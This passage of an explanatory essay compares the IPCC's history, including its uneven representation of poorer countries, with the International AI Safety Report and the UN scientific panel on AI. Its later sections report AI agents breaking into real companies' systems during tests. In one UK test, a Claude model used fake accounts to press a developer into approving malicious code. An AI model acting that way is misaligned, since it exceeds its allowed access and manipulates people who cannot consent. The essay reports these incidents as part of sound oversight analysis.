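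0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95

and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case.

The 2021 report partly did this. It discussed "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes and drew partly on Bamber's study for its warning that the sea might rise by nearly 2 metres. In 2022 Luke Kemp and ten colleagues asked the panel for a special report on catastrophic climate change. Such a report would help an engineer choose the height of a barrier, but a finance ministry would find it harder to use, because its authors could often describe how a disaster might happen but not agree on its probability.

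## Rich and poor countries in climate research

One of Boaz Miller's conditions for trusting agreement among experts is that they come from varied backgrounds. The IPCC's earliest authors did not meet it, since about nine in ten worked in rich countries. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) reports that developing countries resisted accepting the first report, and that Bert Bolin asked, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" The panel's author teams have since become far more international, but they still assess research that rich countries mostly pay for and publish.

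### Citizenship, workplace and training

The Global South consists of the lower- and middle-income countries, most of them in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. It has 84 percent of the world's people, but its institutions have supplied only 31 percent of the contributions to IPCC reports since 1990, according to Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team*. The share has grown over time:

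| Assessment | Authors working in the Global South | Authors who are citizens of the Global South |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | 10% | No record |
| Fifth, 2013–14 | 31% | 37% |
| Sixth, 2021–23 | 38% | 44% |
| Seventh, in progress | 42% | 50% |

These figures come from several counts that group countries differently, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. O'Reilly and colleagues, for example, report the 31 percent for the fifth assessment but put the sixth at 35 percent. The citizenship figures for the fifth and sixth, from Carbon Brief's *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists*, also include former communist countries in transition to market economies.

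Poorer countries have a higher share of authors when counted by citizenship rather than institution, because many of their scientists work in richer countries. Of the 59 authors at British institutions in the seventh assessment, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. By contrast, Saudi institutions have 13 authors, including an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five authors are Saudi citizens. Tandon (2025) also found, in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, that Britain has almost as many authors as all of Africa, which has about 70.

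The author teams look less varied when counted by where people trained than by citizenship. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, by Esteve Corbera and colleagues, traced the careers of the people who wrote the 2014 report on limiting emissions. More of them had trained in the United States and Britain than anywhere else, including many who formally represented other countries. Where authors trained is probably the best guide to which methods they learned, but citizenship matters more to a government that wants its own people to take part.

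All these counts can also hide differences within the Global South, because Tandon's definition includes rich countries such as Saudi Arabia and South Korea. In *Participant Diversity*, Standring grouped countries by income instead. Countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income have about half the world's people but supplied only 14 percent of authors in the sixth assessment.

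Nearly every chapter has a coordinating lead author from a rich country and another from a poor one, but Hughes (2024) reports in *The Order of Scientific Assessment* that all her interview evidence indicated that the one from the richer country ran the chapter. Lead authors also recruit contributing authors, who supply text or data without attending meetings, and usually choose colleagues they already know. In the first four assessments, 90 percent of contributing authors came from industrialised countries.

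### Papers, models and weather stations

IPCC authors can only assess research that exists and that they can find. In 2021 Carbon Brief examined the 100 most-cited climate papers of the previous five years. About nine in ten of their authors worked in the Global North, and fewer than one in a hundred in Africa. Researchers are more likely to see and cite work in well-known English-language journals, so citations are a biased measure of quality.

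Much of the difference comes from funding. The United States spends more than 2.5 percent of its national income on research and development, while no country in sub-Saharan Africa spends more than 1 percent. Indra Overland and his colleagues estimated that funders spent $620 million on climate research about Africa between 1990 and 2020, or about $21 million a year. UCAR was recently spending more than that each year to run NCAR's supercomputing centre in Wyoming. Most of the money for research about Africa came from the United States, Britain and the European Union, and roughly three quarters of it went to institutions in Europe and North America.

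Climate models are even more concentrated. Nearly all the models in the sixth phase of CMIP came from North America, Europe, East Asia and Australia, with one from India and none from Africa.

Africa also has too few weather stations. WMO has estimated that their density is about an eighth of the minimum it recommends. Africa had 37 weather radars by one recent count, compared with 345 in Europe and 291 in North America. An African scientist who wants to check a model's rainfall may therefore have to rely on satellite estimates, which also need ground measurements to correct them.

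### What keeps scientists out

Most scientists need their government to nominate them to work on IPCC reports, through an office called a national focal point. In an IPCC survey about the fourth assessment, only half of the focal points in developing and transition countries said they had nominated anyone, compared with over 90 percent in developed countries. The true gap may have been wider, because only 38 of 194 member countries answered, and those that did were probably the more active ones.

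Some governments nominate people friendly to them, and others do not respond. One African author never heard back from the focal point and had to apply through an international organisation. Tandon (2023), in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, also describes the case of Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst in Paris with French and Algerian citizenship. French officials warned her that competition for their nominations was very tough, so she applied through Algeria, with French support.

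Authors then need an employer who will give them time for the unpaid work. Some American and European universities reduce authors' teaching loads, and coordinating lead authors from rich countries often have a research assistant. The Brazilian scientist Emilio Lèbre La Rovere received no Brazilian funding for his IPCC work and joked that climate change was his hobby. Debra Roberts, who led Working Group II in the sixth assessment while working for a South African city, saw authors with the fewest resources drop out as the cycle grew longer.

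Many universities also cannot afford the journals they need. One chapter leader regularly had to send articles to African professors. Working Group I first arranged free access for its authors in the fourth assessment, but in the fifth, Working Group III could only offer a database and encourage authors to share papers. For the sixth, the United Nations Environment Programme supported a library, which Saheb found very complicated to use.

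IPCC meetings are in English. Less fluent speakers often cannot follow a fast argument well enough to interrupt it, so some chapter teams let them comment in writing. In a survey of IPCC participants, 65 percent agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. This figure probably overstates how open the panel is, because the survey did not reach scientists who had never managed to join.

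Travel takes more time and money for people who need visas. O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed an African author who would have had to fly to another city just to apply for one, and who missed her group's meeting in Delhi. A colleague from her university got an Indian visa but made it only as far as Frankfurt because he had no transit visa. When the pandemic moved meetings online, she kept buying phone data to follow them. Authors who do reach a meeting may have to stay in a cheaper hotel farther away and miss the conversations over breakfast and in the evening.

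Government delegates face similar difficulties at the sessions that approve each summary. About 120 of the 195 member governments usually attend, but only around 40 participate actively. The active ones include Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia, so the division is not simply between North and South. A small country may have no staff to help its focal point, and delegates whose travel the IPCC pays for may have to leave before a late session ends. When the sessions moved online, governments sent larger delegations, but Bayer, Crippa and colleagues (2024) found in *Government Participation in Virtual Negotiations* that they did not necessarily participate more.

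### Whose emissions?

In 1990 the World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, ranked countries by how much they were adding to the greenhouse effect and put Brazil, China and India in the top five. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, attacked the ranking the next year in *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, subtitled "a case of environmental colonialism".

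Their main objection concerned the oceans and forests, which absorb about half the carbon dioxide that people emit. The institute had in effect credited each country with a share of this absorption in proportion to its emissions. A country's net contribution was then

Eᵢ × (1 − S / E)

where Eᵢ is the country's emissions, E is the world total and S is the amount that nature absorbs. Agarwal and Narain argued that everyone on Earth had an equal claim to this natural service. They therefore calculated

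Eᵢ − S × (Pᵢ / P)

where Pᵢ is the country's population and P is the world's, and counted any negative result as zero.

A hypothetical world of 1,000 people emits 1,000 tons, of which nature absorbs 500. A rich country with 100 people emits 500 tons, and a poor country with the other 900 emits the rest. The institute's method attributes 250 of the tons left in the air to each country. Agarwal and Narain's method attributes 450 to the rich country and 50 to the poor one. With the same measurements, the rich country's share of the blame rises from 50 to 90 percent.

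They also objected to treating methane from the rice fields of subsistence farmers like carbon dioxide from private cars, and to leaving out past emissions. Their method can be criticized for giving a country a larger allowance as its population grows. The oceans also absorb more because earlier emissions have raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, so part of the 500 tons is a result of those emissions. But they were right on their central point, that measuring how much carbon dioxide the world absorbs doesn't settle who deserves the credit, and that the institute had presented one answer as plain accounting.

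The 1992 climate convention noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low. It is hard to tell how much the two authors influenced this wording, because developing countries' negotiators were making similar arguments.

A similar dispute reached the IPCC in 1995. A Working Group III chapter valued a human life at $1.5 million in industrialised countries and $150,000 in developing ones, because economists often value safety by what people can pay for it. Developing countries objected, which delayed the report's approval. Hughes cites the view that better oversight of how the authors answered reviewers could have prevented the dispute.

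### Fairness in the scenarios

The 2022 report on limiting emissions drew on hundreds of scenarios, in which models calculate how energy use, incomes and emissions might develop. Most of the models find the cheapest set of global emission cuts that would meet a temperature limit. Many of these cuts are in poorer countries, for example because building a clean power station costs less than replacing a working coal plant early.

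The Indian researchers Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman examined 556 of the scenarios. In every one, average income in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and most of the rest of Asia was still below the world average in 2050. These regions have about 60 percent of the world's people. The researchers also found that rich regions kept using more energy per person. They concluded that the scenarios kept the world unequal and left too much of the effort to developing countries.

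Modellers can reply that a scenario shows where cuts are cheapest, not who should pay for them, and that rich countries could finance cuts elsewhere. Much of the income gap also comes from the standard growth projections that modellers use as inputs, not from climate policy. These points defend the calculations well, but they are a weaker defence of how people use the results. Few of the scenarios include payments from rich countries, and a minister who looks up a region's projected emissions for 2040 may take the figure as a fair target.

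The IPCC acknowledged in its summary that most of the scenarios made no explicit assumptions about global equity. It could do little more, because it assesses the scenarios that research groups submit, and most of those groups were in Europe, the United States and Japan. A more balanced author team might have stated the limitation more prominently, but it could not have assessed scenarios that nobody had produced.

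### Rain without a record

In May 2023 floods and landslides killed more than 500 people in Rwanda and the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists, tried to find out whether climate change had made the rain heavier. Researchers who study such events usually estimate

PR = p₁ / p₀

where p₁ is the yearly chance of such heavy rain in today's climate and p₀ is the chance in a climate without human influence. A ratio of 2 means that warming has doubled the chance.

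Researchers need a long record to estimate either number. If the rain was heavy enough to expect once in 100 years, a record of n years has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of containing at least one such event. That is 63 percent for a century of measurements but only 18 percent for 20 years. With a short record, researchers have to estimate the chance of extreme rain using data from much milder storms. In this case, the group had too few reliable measurements, and the models represented the mountainous region too poorly to make up for them, so the group could not say whether climate change had played a part.

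The same gap appears in the IPCC's 2021 report, which divided the world's land into 45 regions. Eighteen of them, including most of those in Africa, had too little data or published research to judge whether heavy rain had changed. Only two had too little to judge changes in extreme heat. Engineers in much of Africa still design drains and dams with little knowledge of local extremes, as they did in the 1950s.

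### Grants, training and new models

The IPCC's trust fund pays for delegates and authors from developing countries to travel to meetings. Many could not attend without it, but it does not pay for the time they spend writing at home. The fund depends on voluntary contributions, which have recently fallen short.

According to PreventionWeb's *ANALYSIS-Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations*, the panel used its share of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize money to fund scholarships for young scientists from developing countries. The 5 million Swedish kronor, well under a million dollars, could help individuals but not build university departments. Two working groups later gave their chapter teams junior assistants, who were meant to learn how assessments work and make useful contacts. One assistant spent most of his time checking references, while another wrote a large part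 of a chapter without becoming a lead author.

Each working group also has co-chairs from both developed and developing countries. Hughes and colleagues found that this changed less than one might expect, because nearly all the paid staff worked at the institution of the co-chair from the developed country. That co-chair's research interests and contacts then tended to dominate the report. The panel has recently tried harder to get support for the co-chair from the developing country.

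Projects outside the IPCC have done more to fill the research gaps. In 2009 WCRP started CORDEX, a programme of regional models that use a finer grid and take the weather at their edges from a global climate model. CORDEX made Africa an early priority, and African scientists met at workshops to analyse the results. European centres ran most of the simulations, but researchers who could not afford to run a global model gained usable data.

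British funders later paid for a much finer simulation of all of Africa, run on a computer in England. Its points were about 4.5 km apart, so the model could represent large storms directly instead of through a parameterization. Elizabeth Kendon of the UK Met Office and her colleagues reported in 2019 that it projected greater increases in both extreme rain and dry spells than a coarser model did. This suggests that coarse models may understate the danger to Africa, although one model cannot settle the question.

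China, India and Brazil have built their own global models. The Institute of Atmospheric Physics in Beijing had one in time for the first international comparison around 1990, and several Chinese centres now take part. The Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology adapted an American seasonal forecasting model for long climate runs, paying particular attention to the monsoon. Brazil's space research institute joined its own atmosphere model to an ocean model from the laboratory in Princeton. Its scientists reported in 2013 that the combined model had errors in rainfall and sea temperature much like those of other models.

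This borrowing makes the new models less independent, but through them each country has gained people who understand how a model works and can change it. Those people can choose to study the monsoon or the Amazon without waiting for a foreign laboratory to take an interest.

### Do quotas change who has influence?

Some participants think regional balance has added authors without improving the reports. One chapter leader told the InterAcademy Council in 2010 that half of the chapter's lead authors "were not competent", and blamed appointments made for political reasons. A lead author from a developing country wrote that they and similar colleagues had been welcomed but were "out of our intellectual depth".

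Other critics want balance but doubt that counting participants will achieve it. Standring warns that this can become a box-ticking exercise, with teams meeting their targets by choosing people from the same few academic networks. In *Adverse Climate*, a group of IPCC authors criticise "celebrating diversity statistics while power structures remain unchanged". The figures for contributing authors and the interviews about who really leads a chapter support these critics.

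But a small contribution does not prove that an author lacked ability. Colleagues may have ignored the author, and the finished chapter would not show it. An African woman in another survey described herself as qualified, confident and fluent in English, and said, "I was never listened to".

Some working group leaders have tried to change how meetings run. During the sixth assessment, an older author questioned a young woman's expertise. A co-chair of Working Group I then raised the problem before nearly 200 authors, and the staff hired trainers for the next two meetings. An author from the Global South said the training sessions gave people confidence to speak. But the sessions were voluntary, and others complained that the people who most needed them stayed away.

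Supporters of regional balance also point out that it need not replace scientific merit. *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (Standring and Lidskog, 2021) quotes an organiser who first voted for the best-qualified candidates, then added people to improve the balance, and kept about a fifth of the places for missing disciplines. The organiser thought six well-chosen European men could write a very good report, but that it would have "a fraction of the impact" because governments elsewhere would not see it as representing them.

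The other defence is that taking part in the IPCC builds scientists' ability. Another interviewee argued that the best predictor of publishing in leading journals is belonging to an international network, which IPCC authors join when they are appointed. If that is right, some of the benefit will appear only years later, in the papers these scientists publish and the students they train. But Corbera, in *Who writes international climate change reports?*, suggests that the shortage of authors trained in the global South may be a structural problem the IPCC cannot solve. The panel can appoint a scientist from Malawi to a chapter team, but it has no money to fund a doctoral programme or buy a computer for her university.

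## Scientific panels on AI modelled on the IPCC

Despite the IPCC's troubles over money, timetables and representation, people have called for a similar body for artificial intelligence. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that AI needed one. A month later Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the same case in the *Financial Times*. Two bodies now do roughly what they asked for, but neither has adopted the line-by-line government approval that gives the IPCC much of its political weight.

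### The report that began at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 the UK government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. With the support of 28 countries and the European Union, it commissioned a report on what scientists knew about the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, led the work. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the UK set the procedures on its own, gave Bengio full editorial control and limited the initial mandate to one year. The team presented an interim version in Seoul six months after the summit. In a brief dissent added to the report, the Irish member of the advisory panel called its general tone "excessively negative".

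The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up, so the team published two shorter "key updates" that autumn, one on what AI systems could do and one on safeguards. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, had more than 100 expert contributors, who served as writers, advisers or both. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A group of senior researchers, an advisory panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on a combined draft. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated someone to the advisory panel. China nominated a member but the United States did not,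 although most of the leading AI companies are American. The corporate reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers, led by Bengio, had full discretion over how to handle the comments, and they made no policy recommendations.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers evidence published before December 2025, so the newest of it was about two months old when the report appeared. The equivalent gap for the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science was six months. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition was limited to "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems, partly because a new United Nations panel was going to cover the rest.

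### The United Nations panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began as a proposal from an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General. In September 2024, the month the advisory body reported, governments included the idea in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation (AEI, *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, 2025). The General Assembly established the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) observed that both critics and supporters were soon calling it an "IPCC for AI".

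An open call attracted more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. Before the selection, Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* warned that the panel could lose credibility if the choices looked political, and that gender balance might be treated as a formality. The 19 women and 21 men come from all five UN regions, with no more than two from any country, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. They serve as individuals and must disclose financial and personal interests. The UN provides a secretariat but does not review or approve what they write.

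At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They then had about three months to write a report. After meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. It covers seven areas, including economics, human rights and child safety, but not military uses, which the resolution excludes. The panel presented it in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the same resolution created for all governments. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

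The two AI bodies are only partly independent. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other members of the panel were senior advisers to the safety report. The UN report also cites the safety report for some of its main claims. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that a claim is correct, as it is between climate models that share code.

### How they differ from the IPCC

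| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Governments and observers nominate authors, and an elected bureau chooses them | Governments and organisations nominate advisers, but not the writers | The Secretary-General recommends members, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers | The 40 members |
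| Length of a cycle | Five to nine years | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with briefs on single subjects |
| How disagreement appears | Confidence ratings in an agreed text; governments can record objections | The text describes rival views; an adviser dissented in 2024 | "Broad consensus"; no member has to endorse every point |
| What evidence is open | Mostly published papers; the IPCC also publishes review comments and replies | Published research, some of it not peer reviewed | Published research, including companies' own reports |
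| Who pays | Governments, through voluntary contributions | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, supply the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, in money or in kind |

The UN panel also has to write its own rules. Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they left them to the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. At the IPCC, the plenary sets the rules on drafts, conflicts of interest and approval. The dispute over Benjamin Santer's 1995 chapter shows why such rules are worth settling before anyone challenges a report.

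### What the two reports say they do not know

Neither AI body's summary attaches IPCC-style confidence ratings or probabilities to its main findings. Readers have to judge the authors' uncertainty from ordinary words.

The safety report's treatment of "loss of control" is an example. It uses the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems to have the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the chance. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas. They reported that some experts find even human extinction plausible while others dismiss such outcomes, and attributed the disagreement to different expectations about the three conditions. A minister can learn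 from this what experts disagree about, but not how many hold each view or how likely any of them think the danger is.

The UN panel was less consistent about jobs. Its main text reported that in the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15 percent, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel called the contrast evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. But the American figure covers only young workers in certain jobs, and the Danish one, as the panel reports it, has no such limit, so part of the contrast may come from whom the researchers counted. The panel was more careful in its chapter on evidence gaps, where it wrote that current research "does not allow a clear conclusion" about the effects on the labour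 market. A confidence rating beside the claim about institutions would have forced the panel to reconcile the two statements.

The panel's next publication was a brief on an incident that had happened only two months earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision, when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

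Both the evidence and the definition of loss of control changed in the seven months after the February safety report, so what looks like a change in the chair's view may partly reflect the new definition. The brief counts any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is much broader than the report's requirement that control be extremely costly or impossible to regain. The brief expresses its uncertainty well, neither predicting a severe loss of control nor treating the lack of a prediction as a reason for reassurance.

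### Should governments approve the text?

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that negotiators disagreed over how independent the panel should be from governments. The developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding it and a larger one in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. In 1988, by contrast, American officials had insisted on putting governments in charge of the IPCC.

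The case for involving governments is that officials who have argued over a text find it harder to disown. Governments can ignore a panel they do not control, although such a panel is free to publish what it likes. Pouget and colleagues expected the discussions themselves to be useful, because the same officials would meet again in other negotiations. They warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that only the UN's wide membership can give.

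Supporters of independence can point to the IPCC's current deadlock over its timetable and budget. The countries with the most at stake in AI are also strategic rivals, so they would be even more tempted to use a veto. The UN panel also has some political standing without government approval of its reports, because the General Assembly created it and appointed its members, and every government can question it at the yearly dialogue. It will probably not be clear whether that is enough until the panel publishes something that a powerful government dislikes.

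The other common objection to government approval is that it would take too long. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If a quantity doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

2^(t / d)

The tasks would become 3.3 times as long in a year if their length doubled every seven months, and 8 times as long if it doubled every four. Over a six-year cycle, even the slower rate would make them about 1,250 times as long. The trend may not last that long, and it covers only one kind of work, but an assessment on the IPCC's timetable would still describe systems that people had stopped using.

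This is a strong argument against a six-year cycle but a weaker one against government approval. The governments' last written review and the approval session took only about three months of the four years spent on the IPCC's 2021 physical science report. Governments could in principle approve a ten-page summary on AI in two weeks. The greater danger is that they would fail to agree at all, which would delay the summary indefinitely.

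A panel can give governments a say without giving them a veto. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a committee of experts write the annual report and a separate advisory council review and annotate it. Working groups would publish every six months, or more often on urgent subjects, and would release drafts before the wider consultation was complete. Governments could see from the annotations exactly where the objections were, but they could also quote an objection and ignore the finding.

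### One body or two?

Pouget and colleagues thought that no single organisation could meet all the demands on an AI assessment. Including more countries and subjects would win wider support but make the report slower to produce and less coherent. Many governments care more about sharing in the benefits of AI than about the dangers of the most advanced systems, so a report on those dangers alone would seem to them to serve other countries' priorities. The countries most worried about the dangers would have reason to fear that a report on everything would leave them out.

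They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments deeply involved, as at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrow one every year on the risks of advanced AI. They suggested three possible hosts for the annual report: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council, ICSU's successor. But the institutes' future was uncertain, the OECD was somewhat exclusive, and the council had a weaker funding structure.

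The two reports that now exist differ from the two they recommended. The safety report is close to their narrow one, but it still depends on a British secretariat and has no permanent international host. The UN chose a panel of independent scientists that reports quickly, so no body produces an assessment that governments have agreed. The two reports also overlap, because the UN panel's first brief was about loss of control, a central subject of the safety report. Two reports on the same danger could still be useful if different people wrote them and checked each other's reasoning, but Bengio is currently responsible for both.

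### Evidence that companies keep

Climate scientists depended on measurements that governments owned and had agreed to exchange, but much of the best evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it. According to the UN panel, private firms produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the results that the companies choose to share. When Pouget and colleagues examined the interim safety report, its writers had no way to consider confidential data.

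An assessment body can accept this limit and say so, as both have done. It can also use sources that journals have not reviewed, which the safety report does because important AI research often appears outside journals. The IPCC's mistake about Himalayan glaciers shows the risk of relying on such sources. A company's unpublished test results are even harder to check, because outsiders may have no access to the system it tested.

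People who work for the companies would bring knowledge but also conflicts of interest. Oweke notes that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, though governments from every bloc had wanted to protect the panel from the industry. Donors can raise similar doubts. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to funders who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. Disclosure lets readers allow for such ties, but it would not help much if most of the people who understood a system had worked for, or taken money from, the firm that made it.

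### Is it too early for a consensus?

Scientists may not know enough about advanced AI to agree on anything useful. Pouget and colleagues describe areas of agreement that keep shifting as the technology changes. For some future risks, the safety report had to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. This is a concern because the IPCC's judgments were least reliable where evidence was scarce.

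One reply is that neither AI body claims an IPCC-style consensus. The UN panel's task is to record disagreement as well as agreement, and it says only that its members broadly accept the report. Another reply is that governments are making decisions anyway. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may choose the wrong policy, while one that waits for proof may act too late. Verner Suomi and Thomas Schelling disagreed about whether to act early or wait on carbon dioxide around 1980, and better climate models did not settle the argument because it was partly about how much risk to accept.

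Jule Charney's 1979 panel is the best precedent for assessing a subject early, but it had the well-understood physics of radiation to start from. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system's abilities or goals will develop. They can still agree on what systems have already done and on which experiments would settle a dispute. For now, a numerical range for the chance of catastrophe would mostly reflect the opinions of the panel's members.

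### What governments have done with the reports

The clearest evidence is that the panels have access to governments. The 2026 safety report, prepared for that February's AI summit in India, has forewords by British and Indian ministers. The UN panel presented its findings to governments in Geneva, and António Guterres, the Secretary-General, urged leaders to act on them. On 23 September, two days after the panel's brief on the July incident, Bengio told the Security Council that companies offered "no convincing technical solutions" to risks they themselves described as catastrophic (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, had been more restrained in public, and Bengio's bluntness may make it harder for governments that disagree with him to accept the panel as neutral.

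Decisions that either report changed are much harder to find. Bengio and colleagues observe that a few jurisdictions have started to make some risk management practices compulsory, but do not claim the report was the reason. The comparison with climate is also a little unfair, because governments were ready to negotiate a treaty when the IPCC's first report came out. The Global Dialogue has no power to regulate, and there is no treaty negotiation for the AI panel's findings to inform. An early test will come in 2027, when governments review the Global Digital Compact and should have the panel's first comprehensive report.

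## Which parts of the climate record AI safety could copy

When the IPCC started, it could assess thirty years of work from shared laboratories, field experiments and measurements. The AI panels have much less to draw on. Four of the older climate practices have at least a rough counterpart in AI: the shared laboratory, the model intercomparison, the long record and the time-limited joint experiment.

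### A shared laboratory

University researchers who study advanced AI have much the same problem as the meteorologists of the 1950s, because no single university can afford the computers they need. In January 2023 a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing time, data and software. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later with help from other agencies and companies, and the pilot has since supported several hundred projects. Some European scientists have campaigned for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva.

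NCAR's planners wanted $71 million over six years, or roughly $750 million in 2023 prices, so the American proposal for a public AI laboratory was not small by comparison. But NCAR's planned budget was more than four times what all American universities spent on meteorological research, while the AI laboratory's budget would be tiny beside those of the companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent over $200 billion on capital equipment in 2024, much of it for AI, which is more than 450 times the laboratory's proposed yearly cost. Academics could use the laboratory to develop tests and to study models that anyone can download. They could not build anything close to the most capable systems, and what they learned from smaller ones might not apply to those systems.

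Another drawback of a much larger public laboratory is that, if it could train the most advanced AI systems, it would become one more developer of them. NCAR did not have this problem, because its model did not cause the warming it studied. The safest part of NCAR to copy is probably its form of ownership. A consortium of universities could hold its own contracts and go to court, as UCAR did when the foundation tried to break up NCAR.

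### Joint testing

In November 2024 the AI institutes of nine governments and the European Union formed an international network. For its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released openly. By the third exercise, in July 2025, members were testing AI agents and were more interested in testing methods than in the scores.

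These exercises are close to the reverse of CMIP, which compares many models on one experiment. The institutes all tested the same model, so differences in the results came from the testers, who might word a question differently or allow the model more attempts. It makes sense to check for such differences before comparing models, just as one would put two thermometers in the same water before using them in different places. Britain's institute has also released its testing software, Inspect, which lets researchers run one test on many models. Inspect serves part of the purpose that common file formats serve in CMIP.

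The AI safety institutes still have no equivalent of the standard runs that every group must complete and publish to take part in CMIP. They depend largely on companies agreeing to share new models. They also cannot publish everything, because developers could train a model on the test questions, and some answers would help people make weapons.

One British test shows what an outside institute can find. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve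 malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). With 43 runs, the true rate of such behaviour under these conditions could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 percent. If several institutes ran the same test, they could narrow that range and check whether the result depended on one team's set-up.

### Incident reports and capability scores

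Charles David Keeling's instruments took readings whether or not anything unusual was happening, whereas an AI incident enters the record only if someone notices it. In July 2026, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, staff preparing material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January.

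Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. The total had risen from three to four because people looked again, so a yearly count of such incidents would mean little without a record of how thoroughly each company had searched.

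Tests of ability are more regular, but they become less useful as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting their results. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a model that gives correct answers cannot score much above 93 percent.

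Researchers can join old tests to new ones if some models have taken both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for mathematics by assuming that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

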